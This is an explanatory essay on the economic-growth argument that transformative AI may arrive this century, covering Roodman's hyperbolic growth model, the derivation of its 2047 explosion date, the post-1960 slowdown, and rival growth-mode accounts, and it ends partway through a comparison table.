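# The argument from long-run economic growth that this could be the most important century

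## What the argument claims and who made it

The argument from long-run economic growth is a case for taking seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world before 2100. It starts from estimates of the size of the world economy over the past twelve thousand years. On average, growth sped up as the economy got larger, and if that pattern resumed, world output would soon grow faster than ever before. The argument's proponents regard AI as the most likely cause of such a change. They worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco since renamed Coefficient Giving, and published the main texts in 2020 and 2021. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, made the argument part of a broader thesis that the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history.

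### Terms

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals world population multiplied by average income. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) begins its GWP series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. Its figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion.

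The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, so an economy that goes from 100 to 103 has grown by 3 per cent. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at a given growth rate, which is about 35 years at 2 per cent a year and under three years at 30 per cent.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Roodman's example is a virus whose carriers double in number every week. The world economy has grown superexponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate has risen and its doublings have come closer together. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates this with an early human population that needs 3,000 years to double, then 1,000 years, then 300.

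An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. A founder's business plan gives an inside view of a start-up's chances, and the share of all start-ups that grew large gives an outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasters do better when they supplement the inside view with the outside view.

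Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In her work at Open Philanthropy estimating when such AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson calls growth of 30 per cent a year "explosive" and illustrates it with the spread of mobile phones. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

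### Two records that pull apart

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly look at the frontier, meaning the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, and usually use the United States to represent it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. Extending this trend implies that frontier income per person will keep growing at 2 per cent a year until 2100, and that gross world product will grow a little faster while population rises and poorer countries catch up.

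Over a longer period, however, growth in the world economy as a whole has accelerated. In Roodman's data, growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. Simply extrapolating the series gives growth of 30 per cent a year within a few decades.

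The two records are consistent because they measure different things. GWP includes population growth and catch-up growth, while frontier income per person does not. Still, the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. Davidson points out that income per person in the United States, England and France has also accelerated over a long enough period, so the apparent trend depends heavily on where the chart starts. Karnofsky shows this in *This Can't Go On* by plotting the same data twice. The chart that begins in 1950 is close to a straight line and suggests that the trend will continue, while the one that begins in 5000 BCE is jagged and bends upward until it is nearly vertical.

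The older figures are much less reliable. Scholars reconstructed world output in 5000 BCE from scattered censuses and assumptions about the value of subsistence living. Davidson allows that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, which would remove much of the smooth acceleration. For the near future he gives more weight to the frontier record, because its data are recent and better, and he gives the long record more weight the further ahead he forecasts. This makes sense only if whatever drove growth in the distant past could drive it again. We can't tell from the growth data alone whether it could, and based only on those data, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

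### The authors and their purpose

Open Philanthropy funded work on risks from advanced AI alongside farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and other causes. To divide its money among them, it wanted to know how large the effects of AI might be and how soon they might come. Cotra's draft report put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 per cent by 2050 and about 80 per cent by 2100. Davidson remarks that these are high numbers for an extraordinary claim, and he looked to economics for a reason to reject the forecast, which his colleagues had reached by other means. If there were strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year for the rest of the century, AI that produces growth of 20 to 30 per cent could not arrive in that time, and Cotra's estimates would have to be wrong.

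Roodman's work came first, in June 2020, though others had already fitted accelerating curves to human history. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did so for population in 1960, Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years in 1993, and Robin Hanson turned to economic output in 2000. Roodman added a model with random shocks at every moment, so that it generates a distribution of possible histories, and fitted it to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When extended beyond 2019, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047.

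The technical companion to his post, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), takes an outside view of growth and contrasts it with a respectable inside view. On the inside view, world growth should settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. Population growth falls to 0.7 per cent by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection, and American income per person has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Faster growth elsewhere looks like catching up, which ends, as it did in Japan. Roodman hopes to learn something from the conflict between the two views and does not presume that the outside view should win.

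Roodman posted this paper on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, only in May 2026, but the text is still the version dated 15 June 2020. Its estimates start from the GWP of 2019, so the 2047 date doesn't account for the pandemic or any developments in AI since.

Davidson published his report and a plain-language summary of it in June 2021. He assessed Roodman's model, compared it with the models economists use for forecasts to 2100, and considered many objections. He concluded that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

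Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, brought the results to general readers in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) imagines a machine that copies people and asks how it would affect growth. In *This Can't Go On*, he argues that the ordinary rate of growth cannot last on a historical timescale. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years ends up about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, while the galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth must therefore slow, speed up until it reaches some limit, or end in collapse, and in each case the present few centuries are exceptional.

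*Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky 2021) is the post that uses the growth record most directly. In it, Karnofsky asks how strong the evidence for a forecast of transformative AI must be before people should take it seriously. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. If it comes, he sees at least an even chance that humans will soon afterwards cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Multiplying these estimates gives about one in three for the end of human primacy and one in six for the galactic outcome. Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century, "in one sense or another", at 15 to 30 per cent. Economic history bears only on the first step of this reasoning, whether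 transformative AI will arrive by 2100.

The authors were colleagues, and their texts are not independent. Davidson credits Karnofsky with prompting his investigation, and Roodman thanks both men for comments. Karnofsky says that the reports he relies on came from the organisation he helped to run. Davidson, though, sent drafts to outside economists and published a set of reviews.

### The argument in four premises

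None of the three authors sets the argument out as a numbered proof. A reconstruction from their texts runs as follows.

1. Growth has risen with the size of the economy: over the past ten thousand years, the larger world output became, the higher its average percentage growth.
2. A statistical model of that pattern, carried forward, explodes this century.
3. The slowdown since about 1960 does not show that the pattern is over.
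4. AI is the most plausible means of a new acceleration.

Conclusion: transformative AI this century is plausible, and a forecast of it needs no extraordinary proof.

Premise 1 is a claim about the past, and Karnofsky is somewhat cautious about it. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration. Premise 2 adds a particular equation and the assumption that it still applies.

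One objection to premise 3 is that growth at the frontier has not sped up for more than a century. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, and Roodman's own model predicts faster growth after 1990 than has occurred. Proponents answer that there have been lulls before. Davidson's example is the first millennium CE, when growth slowed, perhaps because of Rome's decline, and later recovered.

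The first three premises concern total output and do not involve AI. Premise 4 introduces AI through a causal explanation, which holds that a growing population once supplied the new ideas that fed further growth and that AI systems could take over that role. Without some explanation of this kind, a reader could accept the statistics and have no reason to connect them with AI.

Davidson also reaches the conclusion in two ways that do not rely on Roodman's equation. The first uses standard models built to explain the steady growth since 1900. If machines in those models can replace human workers in nearly every task, including research, the models typically produce explosive growth. This result does not depend on estimates of output in antiquity. The second is that growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons economists do not fully understand, and 120 years of steady growth are too few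 to rule out another rise. Refuting premise 2 would therefore weaken the argument without defeating it, but the remaining argument would no longer give a date for explosive growth.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

In Roodman's model, 2047 is the median date at which GWP, the only variable, becomes infinite, which no real economy can do. The model therefore cannot show that economic history predicts the arrival of AI in about 2047, and the argument does not include that claim. Roodman reads the extrapolation as "directional": output may rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or it may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He writes that he does not know whether most of the history of technological advance lies behind us or ahead of us.

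Despite the 2047 figure, Davidson thinks the economy is more likely to stagnate than to grow explosively by 2100. He gives explosive growth at least a 10 per cent chance, with an unstable central estimate of about 25 per cent. He gives stagnation, in which the world economy by 2100 doubles only about every 50 years, at least a 25 per cent chance, with a central estimate of about 40 per cent.

Karnofsky, who is the most explicit about how he uses the growth record, presents it as a perspective on the burden of proof and not as his main forecast. He quotes Roodman's advice to read the projection "loosely, as merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century". His own forecasts, including an even chance of transformative AI by about 2060, rest on other evidence, chiefly estimates of the computing power that advanced AI would need and surveys of AI researchers. He says that Roodman's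 projection, which he gives as explosive growth by 2043 to 2065, is "not too far" from those dates. The modest conclusion requires only that economic history supply no good reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century, so it would still hold if Roodman's median were 2080.

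## Hyperbolic growth and why it implies a date

The second premise turns the long acceleration of output into a forecast by means of one equation:

growth rate = s·Y^B

Here Y is gross world product and s is a positive constant whose size depends on the units. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the growth rate also doubles if B = 1 and rises by about 41 per cent if B = 0.5. If B = 0, the growth rate stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero.

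With a positive B, the equation makes sense only if people add to one another's growth, for example by copying inventions. Roodman notes that a theory of exponential growth needs no such interaction, because if two separate populations each grow by 2 per cent a year, their total also grows by 2 per cent. But with B = 1, splitting the world into two equal halves with no contact would halve the growth rate of each.

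### From the equation to the date

Multiplying both sides of the equation by Y gives the yearly increase in output:

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

To solve this, collect the terms in Y on one side, which gives Y^(−1−B) dY = s dt, and integrate from a starting output Y₀ at time zero:

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left side gets smaller as output gets larger. The right side falls by the same amount, s·B, every year, and anything that falls by a fixed amount each year eventually reaches zero. It does so at the time T = Y₀^(−B)/(s·B). But Y^(−B) can be zero only if Y is infinite, so T is the explosion date. In terms of the time remaining until T, the solution is:

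Y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

Putting this back into the first equation gives the growth rate at any time t:

growth rate = 1/(B·(T − t))

The constant s has dropped out, so the time remaining is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, B = 1 leaves 33 years and B = 0.1 leaves 333. Every positive B implies a date, though a small B may put it centuries away. The date is just as sensitive to the growth rate. With B = 1, growth of 2 per cent leaves 50 years instead of 33.

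With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B for world output and growth of 3 per cent a year, the formula gives 61 years. Counted from 2019, that is 2080, 33 years later than his median of 2047. To give 2047 with the same exponent, the formula would need growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman derived his date from the whole series rather than from the current growth rate, and the older data pull the curve above the recent record.

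### A worked example

Suppose B = 1 and an economy with an output of 100 is growing by 2 per cent a year. According to the formula, its output will become infinite in 50 years. Because B = 1, output is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it doubles whenever that time halves.

| Years from the start | Output | Growth rate at that moment | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 50 |
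| 25 | 200 | 4% | 25 |
| 37.5 | 400 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 43.75 | 800 | 16% | 6.25 |
| 46.875 | 1,600 | 32% | 3.125 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before and uses up half of the time left. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, because the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … never exceeds 50. After ten doublings, output is 1,024 times its starting level and about 18 days remain.

Other positive values of B change how quickly the doubling times shrink, but their sum is still finite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(−B), of the time the previous one took. For B = 0.55, that fraction is about 68 per cent.

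### Acceleration without a date

Exponential growth never makes output infinite, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth can also accelerate forever without output ever becoming infinite, as in a model that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. In that model, population and technology each affect the other's growth. Roodman points out that Lee tied the growth rates to the logarithms of population and technology, whereas the hyperbolic equation uses a power.

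Suppose, in a version with one variable, that the growth rate equals b times the logarithm of Y. Each doubling of output then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the hyperbolic equation it multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. Successive doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These terms approach zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so there is no date by which all the doublings have happened. Output follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If growth started at 3 per cent and its rate doubled every 50 years, it would reach 48 per cent after two centuries, with output still finite. A hyperbolic economy with B = 1 and the same starting rate would have reached infinite output after 33 years.

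The explosion date depends on assuming that the growth rate rises as a power of output, and that it will keep doing so at levels of output far above any in the data. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not enough to establish the date.

### The straight-line plot

The most persuasive evidence for that assumption is a graph of gross world product, which Roodman plots in three ways. On ordinary axes it looks like a hockey stick. He then makes the vertical axis logarithmic, so that $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are equally spaced. Exponential growth would be a straight line on this scale, but the data bend well away from one. Finally, he makes the horizontal axis logarithmic too and counts time backwards from 2047, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date are equally spaced. The data now lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial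 revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

Taking logarithms of the solution explains the straight line:

log Y = constant − (1/B)·log(T − t)

Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on these axes, with a steepness of 1/B. Roodman's line reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Output on the line grows about 61-fold each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, so B is about 0.56.

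The plot works well as a test of the general shape of growth. Output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and no exponential curve fits that rise well. If growth had responded to size very differently in antiquity than in modern times, the line would have a pronounced bend. A single exponent roughly describes the whole range, and this is a real regularity in the data, as far as the ancient figures can be trusted.

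The plot is a much weaker test of the date, because whoever draws it has to choose the date first. An exponential curve has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate. The line on the double logarithmic plot has three, its height, its slope and the end date, and the analyst can adjust the end date until the points line up. Roodman suspects that von Foerster's team chose a date somewhat informally in 1960 and then fitted a straight line with the date fixed. Roodman's paper counts back from 2050 and his blog post from 2047, and the points appear to form a straight line in both.

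The choice of end date makes little difference for most of the data. Moving it from 2047 to 2100 increases the time remaining from 5000 BCE by less than 1 per cent, but increases the time remaining from 2019 from 28 years to 81. So although twelve thousand years of history can support the slope of the line, the end date depends almost entirely on the last few centuries.

The horizontal scale also stretches recent times. With 2047 as the end date, the 119 years from 1900 to 2019 take up about 27 per cent of the width of the data, while the 5,000 years from 10,000 to 5000 BCE take up about 9 per cent. This stretching straightens the hockey stick. The vertical scale makes errors look smaller. On a scale from $1.6 billion to $500 trillion, an error of a factor of two covers only about an eighteenth of the height, so a curve can be wrong by half the world's output and still appear to touch the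 data.

A line that is close to the actual level of output can still be far off on its growth rate. The values Roodman gives imply that his line passes through about $42 trillion in 2007, when actual output was about $50 trillion, and about $79 trillion in 2019, when it was $74 trillion. Both gaps look small on the graph, but between those years the line rises by more than 5 per cent a year, while actual output grew by a little over 3 per cent. By 2019 the line is rising at more than 6 per cent a year. The graph compares levels, but the explosion date depends on the growth rate, which the line was already overstating.

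### From population to an economic model

A stricter test is whether the size of the economy or population at one date predicts its growth up to the next. The early work did not test this. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who were electrical engineers, fitted the solution to 2,000 years of population estimates and extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. Roodman lists five later papers that fitted versions of the same curve to population or output. He found that they described their methods imprecisely and apparently gave no standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty.

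Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, runs the stricter test on population and also derives the equation from an economic model. He assumes a fixed amount of land, so a larger population lowers income per person unless technology improves. Following Malthus, he also assumes that population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level, so better technology supports more people at the same income. Finally, he assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Because any number of people can use an invention, ten times as many people produce technological progress at ten times the rate.

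Write P for population, A for the level of technology, r for research productivity per person, and a for the percentage by which output rises when the workforce rises by 1 per cent. The assumptions become:

- P is proportional to A^(1/(1−a))
- growth rate of A = r·P

The first line implies that population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. Combining it with the second gives:

growth rate of P = r·P/(1−a)

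This is the hyperbolic equation with population in place of output and B = 1. The value of B depends on how inventions build on one another. In the version above, each person raises technology by the same percentage, whatever its current level. If each invention instead adds a fixed absolute amount, Kremer shows that B falls to about two-thirds. The population would still become infinite at a finite date, so this result doesn't require the growth rate to be proportional to population.

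Kremer compared the population at each date in his million-year series with the growth rate that followed. With B fixed at 1, he found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. When he estimated B from the data, using growth up to the 1960s and giving more weight to longer intervals, he got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. That estimate is almost 11 standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth.

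Kremer considered whether poor data could have produced the result. Random errors should weaken it, because an undercount at one date makes a low population appear to precede fast growth. A bias shared by the scholars who compiled the figures would be more troubling. But he found that his main source presents the view that population rises after major inventions and then levels off, which would tend to hide steady acceleration.

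The value of B is much less certain than its sign. Adding the observations for 1970 and 1980 lowers the weighted estimate to 1.03. Without the weights, adding them raises the estimate from 0.907 to 1.43. Kremer advises readers to take these figures "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

This spread in B greatly affects a forecast. Population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and putting that rate into the formula gives an infinite population around 2001 if B = 1.22 and around 2015 if B = 0.907. Kremer made no such prediction. He left the later observations out of some estimates because birth rates had begun to fall as incomes rose, and he extended his model to allow for this. While income per person stayed near subsistence, output and population rose roughly in proportion, so the same exponent could describe both. After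 1800 income per person rose above subsistence, and population became a poor proxy for output.

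## The slowdown since 1960 and how the model treats it

Kremer ended some of his estimates in the 1960s because population was about to depart from the pattern he was measuring. Population growth has halved since its peak in 1968, and world output still grows, but no longer faster as it gets larger. This slowdown is the main evidence against expecting the long acceleration to continue. The argument's third premise is that the slowdown does not show the pattern is over.

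The table gives average annual growth in each period, calculated from the series that Roodman compiled.

| Period | World output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
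| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

World output growth peaked at 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, fell to about 3 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, and then partly recovered. Output doubled in about 15 years between 1962 and 1977. The next doubling took 23 years, and the one after that, which ended in 2019, took 19. With a scale exponent of 0.55, each doubling should take about 68 per cent as long as the one before, so the two doublings after 1977 should have taken about ten years and then about seven.

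### Why the date of the break varies

World economic growth peaked in the 1960s, so 1960 is a convenient round date for the end of its acceleration. Writers who study frontier economies usually put the end of acceleration much earlier, between about 1880 and 1900, but they are measuring a different quantity.

Despite a century of technological change, France, which Roodman uses to represent the frontier, has recently grown at roughly the same rate as it did before the First World War. In his data, French income per person grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1870 to 1913 and by about 1.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2019. It grew much faster between 1950 and 1973, at about 4 per cent a year, but that boom followed two world wars and a depression.

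World output kept accelerating for another sixty years because population growth more than doubled between the late nineteenth century and the 1960s, and because many countries that had fallen behind the leaders began to catch up after 1950. Neither required faster progress at the technological frontier. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, according to Roodman. Income per person grew at a steady rate throughout, so total US output was growing more slowly at the end of the period than at the start.

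The slowdown looks like a more serious problem for the model the earlier it began. A break in 1960 leaves about sixty years to explain. If growth at the frontier stopped accelerating by 1900, that period is about twice as long, and much of the world's acceleration after 1900 came from the spread of existing techniques and a population boom, both of which run out.

### Alexander's explanation

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the break in 2019, a year before Roodman's paper. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at each date in history against the years remaining until 2020, on logarithmic axes. For most of history, the points lie near a straight line that heads towards a doubling time of zero early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 they leave the line, and doubling times stop shrinking. Alexander declared the singularity, the date at which growth becomes infinite,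 "cancelled" as of 1960.

As with the straight-line plot of output, the shape of this graph depends partly on the end date. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead of 2020 moves the most recent points closer together and makes the bend look milder. But the doubling times stopped falling whichever end date is used.

Alexander's explanation is demographic and relies on the same loop as Kremer's, in which more people make more discoveries, which in turn support more people. The loop works only while extra output leads to extra people. That stopped around 1960 because families began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Extra output now went into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many people but can't invent anything. He thought AI might restore the loop if it could do research.

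Falling population growth is a good reason to expect that world output will not keep accelerating, but it explains less of the sudden drop in growth after the 1960s. Output growth fell by about two percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, and slower population growth directly accounts for only about 0.2 points of that. The rest came from slower growth in income per person. Fewer births could have caused that only by reducing the supply of new ideas, but children born in 1970 would have been too young to invent anything by 1980. Alexander notes that most new technology comes from a few rich countries where population had levelled off earlier, which helps explain the timing but not why growth fell so quickly.

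### Population on its own

Some researchers place the end of hyperbolic population growth later than 1960. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits simple curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. The curve fitted to those three centuries reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's 2026. Yakovenko plots 1 divided by population against time. If B = 1, hyperbolic growth is a straight line on this plot that falls to zero at the explosion date. The points stay near such a line until about 2000 and then bend away.

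But the plot makes the departure look later than it was. Yakovenko's hyperbolic curve gives a population of about 8.5 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. This gap looks small on the plot because the vertical axis shows the inverse of population and has to extend to the much larger values of 1700, when the population was far smaller. The curve also implies growth of more than 3 per cent a year in 2000, and actual growth was less than half that. Judged by growth rates, the break came in the late 1960s or the 1970s.

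Yakovenko then adjusts his curve so that it reaches a maximum instead of going to infinity. The adjusted curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The year of the peak follows largely from the formula he chose, which is symmetrical and places the maximum exactly when the original curve would have gone to infinity. The peak also looks low. His data put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and growth of only 0.8 per cent a year would take it past 8.23 billion within three years.

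When Roodman fits his own model to population alone, the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. That is 145 years later than Yakovenko's date because the two handle the recent data differently. Yakovenko fits a hyperbola to the years before the slowdown and treats what came later as a departure from it, while Roodman includes the slowdown in the data he uses to estimate the date.

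Yakovenko's paper covers population and carbon dioxide, whose annual emissions he also expects to peak in 2030, and he expressly leaves out economic indicators. The paper adds to the evidence that population has left its hyperbolic path, but it does not test whether output has too. Output can still grow through rising income per person, which has provided most of its growth since 2000.

### Testing each observation against the past

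Roodman tested whether the slowdown is compatible with his model of output. At each moment in the model, output grows at the rate the central equation gives for its current size, minus a small allowance for depreciation and plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are independent, so a bad decade affects the next one only by leaving the economy smaller than it would have been.

Roodman tested the model on each observation from 1600 to 2019 by fitting it only to earlier data. For 1820, for example, he fitted the model to the series up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and checked where the actual output of $741 billion fell among them. It was at the 95th percentile, so about 95 per cent of the simulated economies were smaller. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates already included some of the industrial revolution.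 The four observations from 1990 to 2019 all fell at low percentiles.

If the model were correct, the 14 percentiles in this test would be spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, and neighbouring ones would be no more alike than distant ones. The chance of three particular observations all landing above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern, and that growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than one would expect from earlier history.

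In a second version of the test, Roodman used a single set of parameters fitted to the whole series. The percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall with each observation from 1960 onwards. He found no clear sign that the percentiles are unevenly spread (p = 0.49), although he warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal unevenness. He did find that neighbouring percentiles are correlated (p = 0.007). If the shocks were independent, a correlation this strong would occur less than 1% of the time.

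The model can pass the first check and fail the second because the high values of the industrial revolution balance the low values of recent decades. The overall spread looks about right, but the order doesn't fit the model. Growth has good and bad spells that last for generations, and a model with independent shocks can produce them only by chance.

Roodman's 95 per cent range for the date of the explosion is 16 years on either side of 2047, and he puts the probability that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Both figures depend on the model's structure being correct. If a slow spell can last for generations, the true range of dates is much wider, and the chance of no explosion this century is far from negligible.

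The result also depends on how many recent observations are used to fit the model. Roodman has annual figures from 1950 onward, but his preferred fit uses only one per decade, plus 2019. He reasons, sensibly, that annual data contain short-term ups and downs around a trend, which could make the exponent look smaller than it is. Including all the annual data lowers the exponent from 0.552 to 0.429 and moves the median date back 26 years, from 2047 to 2073.

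### The growth rate that 2047 requires

The calculations here are arithmetic on the central equation without shocks, so they only approximate the behaviour of the full model. An explosion in 2047 requires growth in 2019 of 1/(0.552 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. In Roodman's series, growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged about 3.65 per cent a year. Putting that observed rate into the equation gives a later date:

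years remaining = 1/(0.552 × 0.0365) ≈ 50

Counted from 2019, that gives an explosion in about 2069, 22 years after the published median. A hyperbola drawn through the output levels of 2000 and 2019 explodes sooner, in about 2060, but it implies that growth had reached 4.5 per cent by 2019, which did not happen.

A curve that passes through the output of 2019 and explodes in 2047 implies a growth rate at every earlier level of output. At the 1960 level, that rate is about 2 per cent a year, while the economy actually grew by 5 per cent a year over the following decade. At the 1980 level, the two rates are nearly equal, at just over 3 per cent. At the 2010 level, the curve implies 5.4 per cent, while actual growth over the next nine years was 3.6 per cent a year. Growth was faster than the curve during the post-war boom and has been slower since 1990, which is why the percentiles fall steadily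 after 1960.

So the 2047 date assumes that growth will return to the curve, and that the return will start immediately.

### A receding date

Roodman also reports what his method would have forecast using data that ends in 2000. The median explosion date is 2031 with his own series and 2022 with one by the economist Brad De Long. Extending Roodman's series to 2019 moves its median from 2031 to 2047.

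The model's predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019, so the expected wait shrank by three years in nineteen. Exponential growth would have a similar effect. If the growth rate and the exponent B stay constant, the expected wait, 1/(B × growth rate), does too. At 3.65 per cent growth and B = 0.552, it is about 50 years.

Two forecasts are a small sample, and the later one has a standard error of eight years. The two fits also share most of their data, so the 2019 forecast is not an independent test. But growth was already below the rate the model required in 2000. With the exponent of 0.595 that Roodman obtains from the shorter series, an explosion in 2031 required growth of about 5.4 per cent a year in 2000, and the economy had grown by 3.1 per cent a year during the 1990s.

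The receding date means that someone who used this method in 2000 would have wrongly expected growth to accelerate over the next two decades, and nothing in the method would have warned them of the error. It doesn't refute the claim that growth will accelerate again, because a sudden jump in growth would bring the fitted date closer, just as the slowdown has pushed it back.

### Three readings of the slowdown

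The mildest interpretation is that the slowdown is a run of unlucky random shocks. Growth should then return to about 6.5 per cent a year, the rate the equation gives for the present size of the economy, and continue to rise. The date of 2047 depends on this interpretation, because the model can explain several slow decades in a row only as independent shocks. The correlation between neighbouring observations is evidence against this interpretation, and every further decade of growth at 3 or 4 per cent would add to that evidence.

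Roodman leaves open whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". If it is a pause, something has interrupted the link between the size of the economy and its growth, and the link could later recover. Growth would stay near its present rate or drift lower, perhaps for decades, and then speed up. The equation can't predict when this would happen, and a longer pause would further delay any explosion.

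Proponents point to the first millennium CE as an earlier pause that ended. In Roodman's series, world output is the same in 500 CE as in 200 CE, and in 1000 CE it is only about 50 per cent higher than in 1 CE. But the equation ties the growth rate to the size of the economy, so a pause should be measured by how much output has risen without growth rising too. The equation implies that the first millennium's increase in output should have raised the growth rate by only about a quarter. Between 1962 and 2019 output rose eightfold, which should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell. By this measure, the recent departure from the pattern is much larger than the one after Rome's decline, though it has lasted for a far shorter time.

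If the acceleration is over for good, the inside view is right and growth should drift down towards 2.5 per cent a year or less. Each new observation would fall low in the model's predicted range, and the fitted explosion date would keep moving later. Roodman does not accept this view, mainly because economists have no simple explanation for two centuries of nearly constant growth at the frontier, whereas models like Kremer's easily explain why growth would accelerate. Without such an explanation, he finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth is only a pause in the acceleration, though this gives no indication of when a pause would end.

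Another twenty years of growth near 3 per cent would be strong evidence against a random lull. It would do little to show whether the slowdown is a pause or permanent, because the two produce the same growth figures until the pause ends. Deciding between them depends on what caused the slowdown and whether anything could reverse it.

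## Steady acceleration or a few separate growth modes

The main rival to the idea of a long acceleration describes economic history as a few eras, or growth modes (foraging, then farming, then industry), each with its own roughly steady growth rate. On this view, growth sped up during the transitions between eras but had no clear upward trend within them. If this is right, steady growth at the frontier since 1900 needs no special explanation, because growth is normally steady within an era. The slowdown would then be neither a pause in a long acceleration nor the end of one, and there would be no accelerating trend for the economy to return to.

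Both sides accept that the world economy grows far faster now than it did in 10,000 BCE. They disagree about whether growth accelerated steadily or through a few separate modes, and so about whether the economy's size contributed to the acceleration.

### How two jumps can pass for a curve

The table compares a hypothetical economy that has only ever grown at three rates with a hyperbola that starts at the same level and reaches infinity 10,000 years later. The economy grows by 0.03 per cent a year for 9,000 years, by 0.3 per cent for the next 900, and by 3 per cent from then on. With continuous compounding, its output rises about 15-fold in each of the first two eras and again in the first 90 years of the third.

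| Years before the end date | Output with two jumps | Output on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 300 | 122 | 61 |
| 100 | 221 | 221 |
| 30 | 1,810 | 910 |
| 10 | 3,290 | 3,290 |
| 0 | 4,450 | infinite |

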